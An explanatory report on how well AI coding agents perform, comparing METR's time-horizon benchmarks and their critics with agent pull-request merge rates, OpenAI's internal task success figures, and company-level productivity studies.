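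The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI, so a model had to improve only a little for its horizon to rise from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more improvement, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Part of the early growth therefore overstates how much the models improved.

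Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of progress at software tasks even where "hours of human work" is the wrong unit. But nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks longer than 30 hours. It could flatten again or become steeper, so moving from one working week to two might be a small step for a model or a very large one.

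In their data, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. This would have happened about 60% of the time if each attempt were independent and had the success rate that METR's method predicts. Whether an agent succeeds therefore depends a good deal on which task it gets, even among tasks of similar length, and much less on luck from one attempt to the next.

### Witkin's objections

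In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, because they are scored automatically, involve no other people and rarely penalize a single mistake. METR rated its original tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they resembled difficult real work, and no model in that study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result.

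METR accepts much of this in its own account of the method. It describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, reports that agents do worse on messy ones, and warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's 8-hour day of work. The disagreement is over how useful the measurements are given these limits. Witkin's 30% comes from models now well over a year old, so it is better evidence of the gap between clean and messy tasks than of what agents can do today.

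Witkin also found that many of the original tasks might have been in the models' training data. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families from METR's main source, and 11 of these had public solutions. This could exaggerate progress if newer models have memorized more of the answers. The problem is serious for any test that uses public material, though METR keeps some tasks private, which helps, and no model could have done the Bun rewrite from memory.

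Witkin also criticizes METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people. By his count, METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people its staff knew professionally. It paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more. But METR asked them to work as fast as they could, and Witkin notes that it paid bonuses for speed, including one for beating everyone else's time. METR still thinks its times are probably too long, because the people had so little context.

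If slow workers made every human time three times too long, every horizon would also be three times too long, and a horizon of a working week would really be about 13 hours. The doubling time wouldn't change. At 3.6 months per doubling, the models would reach any given horizon about six months later than the chart shows (log₂ 3 × 3.6 = 5.7). A bias that grew with the length of the task would be a bigger problem, because it would make progress look faster than it was. That could happen if people paid by the hour worked slowly mainly on the long tasks.

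Some critics think METR's results are too low. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR doesn't test models inside Claude Code or Codex, even though those harnesses produced much of the improvement programmers noticed in 2025. METR lists both among its available harnesses and picks one for each model after a round of trials. A company with a better harness might still get more from a model than the model's time horizon suggests.

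### Which kinds of generality these tests measure

The tests are best at showing whether an agent can handle many kinds of software work. FrontierCode draws on 36 repositories and uses three times as many programming languages as SWE-bench Pro, while METR's tasks include machine learning and cybersecurity as well as ordinary programming. An agent that does well on all of them can do more than fix one kind of bug. But every task is technical work on a computer, so the results can't show whether agents are capable at other kinds of work.

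Private tasks and SWE-AGI only partly test how agents handle unfamiliar work. Private tasks stop a model from recalling the exact answer, and SWE-AGI's use of MoonBit stops it from relying on a familiar language. But a private bug can closely resemble many public ones, and SWE-AGI's file formats are old, so a model may already know them. A harder test would use an in-house language and a system with no well-known equivalent.

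Agents work without help on these tests, which makes them look highly autonomous, but someone has already chosen the task, written it down and decided what counts as finished. The rules also reward guessing, because an agent that stopped to ask, for example, whether last year's invoice reports should change would get no reply and probably no credit.

METR's repeated runs show that agents are fairly consistent on any one task. They can't show how an agent does over several months on the same project, when it has to build on its own earlier decisions and people keep changing what they want. The tests also leave out most of the unwritten knowledge that real work depends on. This may be one reason why, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents inside the company succeeded at only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, when the horizon on METR's tasks was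 about to reach a week.

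## How often agents succeed at the work people give them

Every agent gets the same tasks on a benchmark, but at work people choose which jobs to hand over, explain them well or badly, and step in when something goes wrong. Public pull requests record some of the results, and AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own staff's use of agents.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

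The main public collection of pull requests by coding agents is AIDev, which Li and colleagues assembled from GitHub. It holds 930,292 pull requests by five agents (Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories. Devin and Copilot open pull requests from their own accounts. The other three use the account of the developer who launched them, so researchers have to identify their pull requests by traces such as "codex/" at the start of a branch name or a line crediting Claude as co-author.

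Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, started from AIDev and added pull requests up to November 2025. They kept only Python projects with more than 100 stars, which left 489 repositories and 9,428 merged or closed agent pull requests.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6,057 | 5,451 | 90% |
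| Claude Code | 219 | 166 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 874 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 291 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 512 | 38% |

The overall merge rate was 77%, but Codex supplied almost two thirds of the pull requests, and the rate for the other four agents together was 55%. The table also isn't a fair ranking, because someone who opens a pull request under their own name may well review the code first and discard bad attempts, whereas the failed attempts of an agent with its own account may be public.

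Maintainers merged narrow, well-defined changes more often than changes that required a wide understanding of the project. This fits the idea that agents struggle with unwritten project knowledge, though the difference shrank in the last quarter of the time between each project's first and last agent pull requests. The overall merge rate stayed fairly steady across the four quarters, but agents may still have been improving, because a quarter could be a few days in one project and months in another.

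Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from humans, and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely. All the agents' changes came from models that are now at least a year old.

### How much depends on the project

A maintainer's decision on a pull request depends on the maintainer as well as the code. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) estimated how much the receiving project matters, mainly from how long a pull request waits before a person or bot merges or closes it.

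Russo illustrates the method with two repositories. One resolves three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the other after 20, 40 and 80 hours. Within each repository the waits differ by a factor of four, but the typical waits of the two repositories differ by a factor of 20. The share of variation that lies between repositories is

between-repository variance ÷ (between-repository variance + within-repository variance),

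which is about 0.9 in this example if we measure waits on a logarithmic scale.

Across 392 real repositories, differences between repositories accounted for 39% of the variation in how pull requests fared, after Russo allowed for the size and type of the change, which agent made it, and features of the repository such as its popularity and programming language. The other 61% was variation among pull requests within the same repository. Two similar changes by the same agent can therefore fare very differently in two projects that look alike from outside. The 39% figure doesn't show whether the project matters more than the agent, because the calculation had already removed the average differences between agents.

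The fate of people's pull requests also depends on the project, but less than that of agents' pull requests. In 280 repositories that had received both kinds, Russo found that the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). When waits run to hours, an agent's pull request typically takes about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average, and a person's takes about 2.2 times as long. Rejections also varied more between repositories for agents than for people. The role of the developer who launched the agent explained little of the difference. Too few projects had written rules about agents for Russo to test whether such rules explained it.

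This makes merge rates from different sets of projects hard to compare. Suppose a strict project merges 40% of agents' pull requests and 50% of people's, while a lenient one merges 85% and 90%. Agents have the lower rate at both. But if agents send 100 pull requests to the strict project and 900 to the lenient one, and people do the reverse, the combined rates are 80.5% for agents and 54% for people.

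*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-supported and human pull requests, using 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. Across all the projects, both kinds changed test code about equally often, around 60% of the time. But within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high if it was agent-supported. Agents added new tests more often than people did, but were less likely to modify or delete old ones. Changing an old test requires working out what it was for, while writing a new one is fairly self-contained, so agents may be doing less of the work that depends on a project's history.

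### Why merge rates mislead

Public merge rates can overstate how often agents succeed on their own. For example, an engineer might give an agent ten jobs, discard four of the results, repair two, and open pull requests for those two and the four that looked fine. If the maintainer merged both repaired changes and three of the others, the public merge rate would be five out of six, or 83%, but the agent would have succeeded alone at only three of the ten jobs. Neither figure would count jobs the engineer thought were too hard to give the agent.

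The failures disappear before anyone can count them, and studies also miss some of the agents' other work. For example, a change by Claude Code counts as human if the developer turns off the line that credits it as co-author. Milanese and colleagues therefore call their comparison group primarily human. A study that misses many agent changes can still estimate how often such changes are merged, but only for developers who leave traces like the co-author line in place, and they may use agents differently from developers who don't.

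A merge doesn't prove that anyone checked the code. In AIDev's selection of more popular repositories, 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Those that received a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Russo found that projects merged agents' pull requests within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, about three times as often as people's. Some of those developers had probably read the code before opening the pull request, and others may have trusted the agent, but the record is the same in both cases. When METR had maintainers review changes without knowing who wrote them, it estimated that they would reject about half of those that passed the automatic tests.

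A maintainer may reject a sound change because someone else made it first or because nobody wants the feature. Merge rates are good evidence that real projects accept many changes made by agents, but they don't measure how often agents succeed at the tasks people give them, because nobody recorded all of those tasks.

### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

An AI company can see the jobs that never became pull requests. In September 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of tasks that its research staff gave to coding agents. Success generally rose between January and July across tasks of several lengths, but the agents still needed a lot of steering. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention.

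The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters because a system that can do three days' work with daily correction is useful, but has shown much less autonomy than one that can do the same work without it.

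OpenAI's November report focused on tasks that agents finished without intervention. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. A task that an agent completed after one correction doesn't count as a success, so the figures measure autonomy better than they measure how often researchers eventually got what they wanted.

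Success also varied widely by type of work. The rates below cover August to mid-October. Most come from OpenAI and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and those for technical questions and for building environments come from the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

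| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

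Agents succeed least often at writing difficult software, while communication is near the top, which counts against the view that coding is their special strength. But the kinds of work may differ in length, and they certainly differ in how easy mistakes are to notice. Serving code that doesn't work tends to fail visibly, whereas a summary may look good even if it leaves out the most important result. The low rates also come from specialized work at the edge of what anyone knows how to build, so an agent might do much better on the accounting company's invoice report.

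OpenAI has published one other record in which people didn't pick the individual jobs, in *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast*. An alert about a slowdown automatically starts a Codex agent, which investigates and proposes a fix for an engineer to review. In just over three months, the agents worked on more than 1,700 cases and found the cause of over 600, or roughly 35%. This record includes attempts that led nowhere, which merge rates mostly leave out. The success rate could be higher, because some of the other cases may have been false alarms or still in progress. To prepare, the engineers had spent a long time building more than 30 tools for this sort of investigation, then writing their method down for Codex and refining it on past slowdowns.

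Researchers find agents useful despite the failures. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). An agent can save time even if it fails on most tasks. Suppose a task takes six hours by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes one. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time and the researcher otherwise starts again, the average time is 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours. That saves more than an hour per task if the check catches the failures. TechRadar reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

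By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The figure is a share of the company's work, weighted by how long the work would take people. It doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds at the tasks people give it, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates.

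### An AI judge and a changing workload

For the September report, OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines records and sorts them into categories, instead of having people read all these sessions. The classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. Leaving them out could bias the results in either direction. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

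OpenAI's task lengths are also estimates. It sorted tasks by how long it thought a person would need, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. If OpenAI's estimates are too high, the two-to-four-hour band contains many tasks that one of its researchers could finish in 30 minutes, and the agents look more capable than they are. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so the September and November figures aren't directly comparable.

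EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the agents. Suppose, for example, that researchers give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing serving code (25%). If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, overall success rises from 36% to 52% without any change in the agents.

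In January most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, and OpenAI singled out technical help and monitoring, which had the two highest success rates in the November figures. How much this lifted the results for two-to-four-hour tasks depends on how many of those tasks were technical help or monitoring.

People also become more ambitious as agents improve, which has the opposite effect. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex users inside and outside OpenAI. Among people with individual accounts, the share who had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect. A three-hour task in October may be vaguer or involve more unfamiliar code than one in March, because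 researchers have learned that agents can cope with the simpler ones.

The task mix probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%, because the models also improved a lot on fixed tests over the same months. Measuring how much the task mix does explain would require giving old and new agents the same requests.

### Naam's sixteen minutes

OpenAI's agents, left alone, fail at more than half of tasks that take an afternoon, which is still far short of METR's horizon of a working week. The technology writer Ramez Naam centred an argument against forecasts of imminent superintelligence on this gap. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, he used a success rate of 80%, a more demanding standard than 50%, and calculated that OpenAI's agents reach it only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes.

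Naam added figures from a similar chart of success by task length, which Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini Argon model. In that chart, the success rate was 80% for tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show whether Google's agents are improving.

To predict time horizons from benchmarks, Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many tests. Among models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on the index, so a new model's score can be used to predict its horizon. Naam found that the predicted horizon was 33 times the 16 minutes from OpenAI's records, or about nine hours, and 41 times the 9 minutes from Google's, or about six hours.

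Most of the gap would remain even without the extrapolation in those predictions. According to Naam, METR measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's nine, and Mythos Preview was older than the latest models.

Naam says the forecasters did their best before real data existed, and credits METR with trying to make its tasks more realistic. More importantly, Naam claims the gap is growing. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's results would predict. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would mean only a delay of about a year and a half, the time five doublings take at METR's latest rate of one every 3.6 months. If it keeps growing, we will learn less and less about real work from progress on benchmarks.

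### Whose minutes?

An hour of work in METR's data may not mean the same thing as an hour in OpenAI's. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people who had expertise in the relevant field but were new to the particular code. Suppose the invoice report would take a skilled contractor three hours to fix and the company's own engineer 20 minutes. An agent that fixed it would have completed a three-hour task by METR's measure, but a 20-minute task by the measure of a company that estimates its own engineers' time.

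Naam acknowledges this and says experts may be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten would cut the gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four. But this adjustment is right only if OpenAI's and Google's estimates refer to the time their own experts would take. OpenAI's September report describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If the estimates refer to a capable outsider, they are already comparable with METR's, and the gaps remain 33 and 41.

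### Why the choice of 80% matters

The size of the gap also depends on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check with the same kind of curve that METR fits. That curve assumes that the log-odds of success, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for a success rate p, fall by a constant amount each time a task doubles in length, so the first step is to convert each success rate to log-odds.

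This calculation uses 2.8 hours as the typical task length in the two-to-four-hour band and 5.7 hours in the four-to-eight-hour band. In October the log-odds of success were −0.16 in the shorter band (46%) and −0.62 in the longer one (35%), so doubling the length lowered the log-odds by 0.46. A 50% success rate has log-odds of 0, so reaching it takes 0.16 ÷ 0.46 = 0.35 halvings from 2.8 hours, which gives about 2.2 hours. An 80% success rate has log-odds of 1.39, so reaching it takes (1.39 + 0.16) ÷ 0.46 = 3.4 halvings, which gives 16 minutes. The same method gives the March figures.

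| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because Naam's figure includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. A curve based on two points is also uncertain, especially for tasks much shorter than either. Still, the calculation suggests Naam is right that the 80% horizon hardly grew. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but still very fast.

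At a 50% success rate, METR's working week of 40 hours is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in OpenAI's records. If OpenAI's estimates refer to experts who are ten times faster than METR's testers, the gap shrinks to less than a factor of two at 50% and about a factor of three at 80%. The same records can therefore be read as showing either rapid progress or almost none.

The right success rate depends on how the agents are used. A company that wants to stop checking an agent's work needs more than 80%, so Naam's choice is lenient for that purpose. A researcher who runs four agents at once and reviews their work can do well with 50%.

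### Requests that nobody could fulfil

The 80% horizon may have stayed short partly because of failures unrelated to task length. Real requests can be ambiguous or impossible to fulfill, and tools sometimes break. Benchmark designers try to remove such problems, but OpenAI found many still in SWE-bench Pro when it audited the benchmark.

If a fifth of requests are impossible, no agent can reach 80% on tasks of any length. If one in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others (0.8 ÷ 0.9) to succeed at 80% overall. With the slope of 0.6 used for METR's curve earlier, that cuts the 80% horizon by more than half and the 50% horizon by less than a quarter.

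Mistakes by the AI judge would have a similar effect. If the judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an agent that succeeds 87.5% of the time would appear to succeed 80% of the time (0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8). A true rate of 50% would still appear as 50%.

Naam raised OpenAI's own figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Naam says that varying this adjustment doesn't change the overall conclusions much. The Google figure seems to have no such adjustment, so the gap of 41 is less reliable than the gap of 33.

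Some of these failures should still count from an employer's point of view, because many jobs involve working out what an ambiguous request means. An agent that sensibly asks a question may also lose credit under OpenAI's November measure, since the answer could count as an intervention.

### How others have responded

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used Naam's chart to support the view that AI is a normal technology. Hanania was replying to a critic called Mouthy Infidel, who had argued that exponential growth on METR's tasks, Epoch's index and RE-Bench (a set of AI research tasks) points to very short timelines. Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading a METR horizon as the length of job an agent can take over at work. It is weaker evidence against the claim that agents are improving quickly, because success rates on the longer tasks in OpenAI's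 records more than doubled in seven months.

METR agrees with part of Naam's case. In one judgement task in its November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Lee pointed out in April that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards on whether the work was good. So the remaining dispute is mostly about the size of the 33-fold gap. It partly reflects how people measure time and success, and partly reflects a real weakness that doesn't show up in METR's cleaner tasks.

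OpenAI could settle much of this with the records it already has. It could draw a random sample of requests from March, restore the code as it stood then, and run the newest agents on them, which would remove the effect of a changing workload. It could time researchers doing some of the tasks by hand to measure how long they take an expert. It could also have people mark a few hundred outcomes without seeing the classifier's results, which would show how often the classifier was wrong.

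## Whether more code has meant more finished software

An agent could complete every coding task it was given without helping a company finish more software, because someone still has to decide what a feature should do, review the code, deal with problems and release the result. Companies that adopt an agent should finish more work if it can do the whole job, but if it only writes code, most of the delay should move to the other steps. The amount of software companies finish is therefore indirect evidence of how general an agent's capability is, since a company can also stop a capable agent from doing those steps.

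### How the other steps limit the gain

Suppose a feature takes 100 hours of work, 30 of them spent writing code. If an agent makes the writing five times faster, those 30 hours become 6 and the total falls to 76. The team can then finish about 1.3 times as many features (100 ÷ 76). Even if writing the code took no time, the team could finish only about 1.4 times as many (100 ÷ 70). An agent that made every step five times faster would raise output fivefold.

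The 30% figure is realistic. The consulting firm Bain estimates that writing and testing code makes up roughly 25% to 35% of the work, according to Dubach in *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*. With those shares, output would rise by a factor of 1.25 to 1.39.

The calculation assumes that the other 70 hours stay the same. If agents' code takes longer to review and correct, those hours will grow, and if they reach 94, there will be no gain.

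### More code at 700 companies

Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied what happened when companies adopted coding agents. Their data came from Jellyfish, a firm that tracks software teams' work for its customers, and covered 300 million work events at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary, they compared companies that adopted agents at different times. For example, if pull requests rose by 40% at a company that had just adopted agents and by 17% at similar companies that hadn't yet, this method would attribute the 23-percentage-point difference to the agents.

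Companies that adopt AI heavily may have been more productive to begin with, so comparing them with low adopters could overstate AI's effect. Jellyfish advertises that companies in the top quarter for AI adoption handle twice as many pull requests as low adopters. Chen and Stratton found that adopting agents raised the number of pull requests by only 23%.

Lines of code rose by 30%. The number of completed issues (single tasks in a tracking system such as Jira) and epics (larger features made up of several issues) rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, but a smaller one is still possible.

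In the 100-hour example, code and finished features rise together because each feature needs the same amount of code. At these companies, code rose by 30% and finished issues by 12% at most, so code per finished issue rose by at least 16% (1.30 ÷ 1.12). The issues hadn't become larger or more complex, according to UA.News' *Study*. The extra code may have gone into corrections, longer ways of doing the same thing, or work that nobody entered in the tracking system.

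The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49% after adoption, from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to 25%. For every 100 pull requests before adoption there were 123 afterwards, so the number that needed no changes rose from 87 to about 92. This is a rough calculation from averages, but an increase of only 6% would help explain why finished work barely rose.

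Companies responded by having more people review code, and the share of employees who did so grew by 14%. By March 2026 about 80% of the companies also used AI review tools, but Pipeline Mag reports that these tools took part in only 10.8% of pull requests. The study found that comments per pull request rose by 35%, but AI tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If people wrote as many comments per pull request as before, the AI tools' comments alone would have raised the total by 30%. Unless the study excluded those comments, most of the increase could have come from the tools.

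### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), from MIT and the Wharton School, followed more than 100,000 individual developers instead of companies. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of which tools each developer used. They looked at autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer in real time, and autonomous agents that work on a task independently and return a pull request. The real-time agents were mainly GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, and the autonomous ones were Copilot's and Codex.

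The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active exactly a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison, because many were probably using AI without leaving a trace. Both developers also had to be active at the time of adoption, since people often try a new tool when they have a lot to do. The same method showed very small effects for two products without AI, which suggests that most of the increase in coding didn't come simply from busy people trying new things. But the study wasn't an experiment. METR's trials of individual developers were controlled, though they don't follow the work through to release.

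| | Companies after adopting agents (Chen and Stratton) | Developers after adopting real-time agents (Demirer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +741% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +65% |
| Finished work | No significant change in issues or epics | +20% in releases |

The 741% is an average of each developer's percentage change, so it doesn't mean that these developers together wrote eight times as much code. People who wrote little beforehand can raise the average a great deal. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%.

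The 741% and 20% figures also cover different groups of developers. The researchers could measure a percentage change in releases only for developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. Their tables list about 14,000 such developers among the 121,000 who adopted agents. Since the researchers found that AI raised commits less among more active developers, the difference in groups might explain some of the drop.

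Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and real-time agents raised them by 20%, which together make about 32% (1.10 × 1.20). The study's total for all three kinds of tool was 30%, so autonomous agents seem to have added many commits but few releases. Pipeline Mag reports that in a later version of the study, with more than 500,000 developers, autonomous agents raised commits by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by 30%, the same figure as the earlier total.

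Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh effort, such as reviewing. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the effort stays the same, the later stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on what it receives, and σ is how easily more of that input can replace effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that extra input replaces effort poorly. With θ at 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a blog post named after the paper, muratbuffalo (2026) relates the model to Amdahl's law, the rule from computer design that also governs the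 100-hour example. The model describes a bottleneck well, but it can't prove that human review causes it, because the researchers estimated σ from the same drop-off they wanted to explain.

### Whether the code lasts

More code could also create more work later. According to Tandemly's *When agents commit to open source*, researchers at TU Delft and UC Davis followed 110,000 pull requests from five coding agents in open-source projects. Projects merged these about as often as people's pull requests, or more often, but the agents' code had more churn, meaning that more of it was later changed or removed. Churn can be a sign of poor code, or of agents working on new features that were changing quickly anyway.

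A University of Chicago study had more favourable results. LeadDev reports that companies using Cursor's agent by default merged 39% more pull requests than others, with no significant short-run rise in reverts, which undo a merged change. The study compared 24 organizations that used the agent with only eight that didn't. Both studies could be right, because a short-run revert usually means that something broke, while code can work and still need rewriting three months later.

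Dubach cites June 2025 data from the company Faros AI on over 10,000 developers. Teams with high AI adoption completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but they had 9% more bugs and their reviews took 91% longer. This is weaker evidence than Chen and Stratton's because the better teams may have adopted AI first, but in both, pull requests rose much faster than completed work.

### Why finished work has risen so little

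The doubling in requested changes is the best evidence that the agents themselves fell short. Pull requests hadn't become larger, so their size doesn't explain the increase. METR's blind review also supports this, since maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests.

Stricter rules could have had a similar effect, however. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-written code caused outages, the company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for such code. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and he or she had time to look at the junior's work about once a week. The wait would have been just as long if the code had been excellent. The study can't separate the effect of worse code from that of stricter review, and in this case worse code led to the stricter review.

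Longer waits are even weaker evidence about the quality of the code, because waiting times can grow faster than the number of pull requests. In the simplest model of a queue, if a reviewer can handle ten pull requests a week and the number arriving rises by 23%, from 6 to 7.4, each one takes about 53% longer to get through. The extra reviewers should have offset some of this. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merged slightly faster than people's in open-source projects. That is consistent with the Harvard result, since a longer queue can delay both agents' and people's pull requests.

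Many companies also haven't reorganized around agents. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the Harvard study, suggests that cautious companies give AI mostly low-risk maintenance, and that engineers spend the time they save on testing or fixing old problems in the code. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals, reported by IT Brew, 85% said AI had shifted the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and checking it. But these are opinions about where the delay is, and they don't show whether agents could do the checking.

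Some teams have tried to remove the bottleneck altogether by dropping human review. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking* (Willison, 2026) describes one whose agents write and test code from specifications and example scenarios. If many companies did this and finished more software without more failures, old review habits would look like the main obstacle. But *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani) argues that the right amount of review depends on the damage a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. The accounting company would have good reason to keep a reviewer for its tax export even if the agent were usually right.

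Agents can also save one person time while making more work for a colleague. Scientific American reports that engineers sometimes end up helping co-workers whose AI-built software is incomplete. A study of individual developers can count the extra code but miss the time colleagues spend helping. Chen and Stratton's company-wide figures include both, which may be one reason their results are less favourable to agents.

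Releases are a crude measure of value. A release can contain one fix or fifty, and a team that publishes monthly will have 12 releases a year however much its agents do. Completed issues are a better measure, but they leave out work that nobody recorded. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at what people used, in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on the download site SourceForge. New apps have become more common overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a smaller share reached even a modest number of users. Either many of the extra apps weren't much good or people hadn't found them yet. These figures exclude software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, where agents might be adding more value.

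Both studies also describe older agents. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted agents in 2025, and both studies' records of coding work end in March 2026. By then 95% of the companies in the Harvard study had adopted agents, but many were still working out how and when to use them, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). Agents at OpenAI improved greatly between March and October, so results for the latest models could be much better. Chen and Stratton expect the delay to shrink if agents' code needs less review. That would reduce the time spent on corrections, but not on deciding what a feature should do.

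## What personal experience with coding agents can show

Averages over hundreds of companies don't show what happens when one developer works with an agent, and many people judge coding agents by such sessions, their own or someone else's. Luu reports that even people with good judgement about models rely mostly on their own and others' impressions, because benchmark results are no more informative. METR tested the accuracy of these impressions by randomly assigning when developers could use AI, then comparing what the developers believed had happened with what actually happened.

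### Slower, but convinced they were faster

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains the procedure. The developers picked tasks of an hour or two from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed AI on some of the 246 tasks and barred it on the rest. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. For tasks where AI was allowed, they also estimated how much time it had saved. The trial couldn't be blind because the developers knew whether they were using AI.

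The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, according to the paper's abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints. So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developer believed it would have taken about 149 without it (119 ÷ 0.8). Experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

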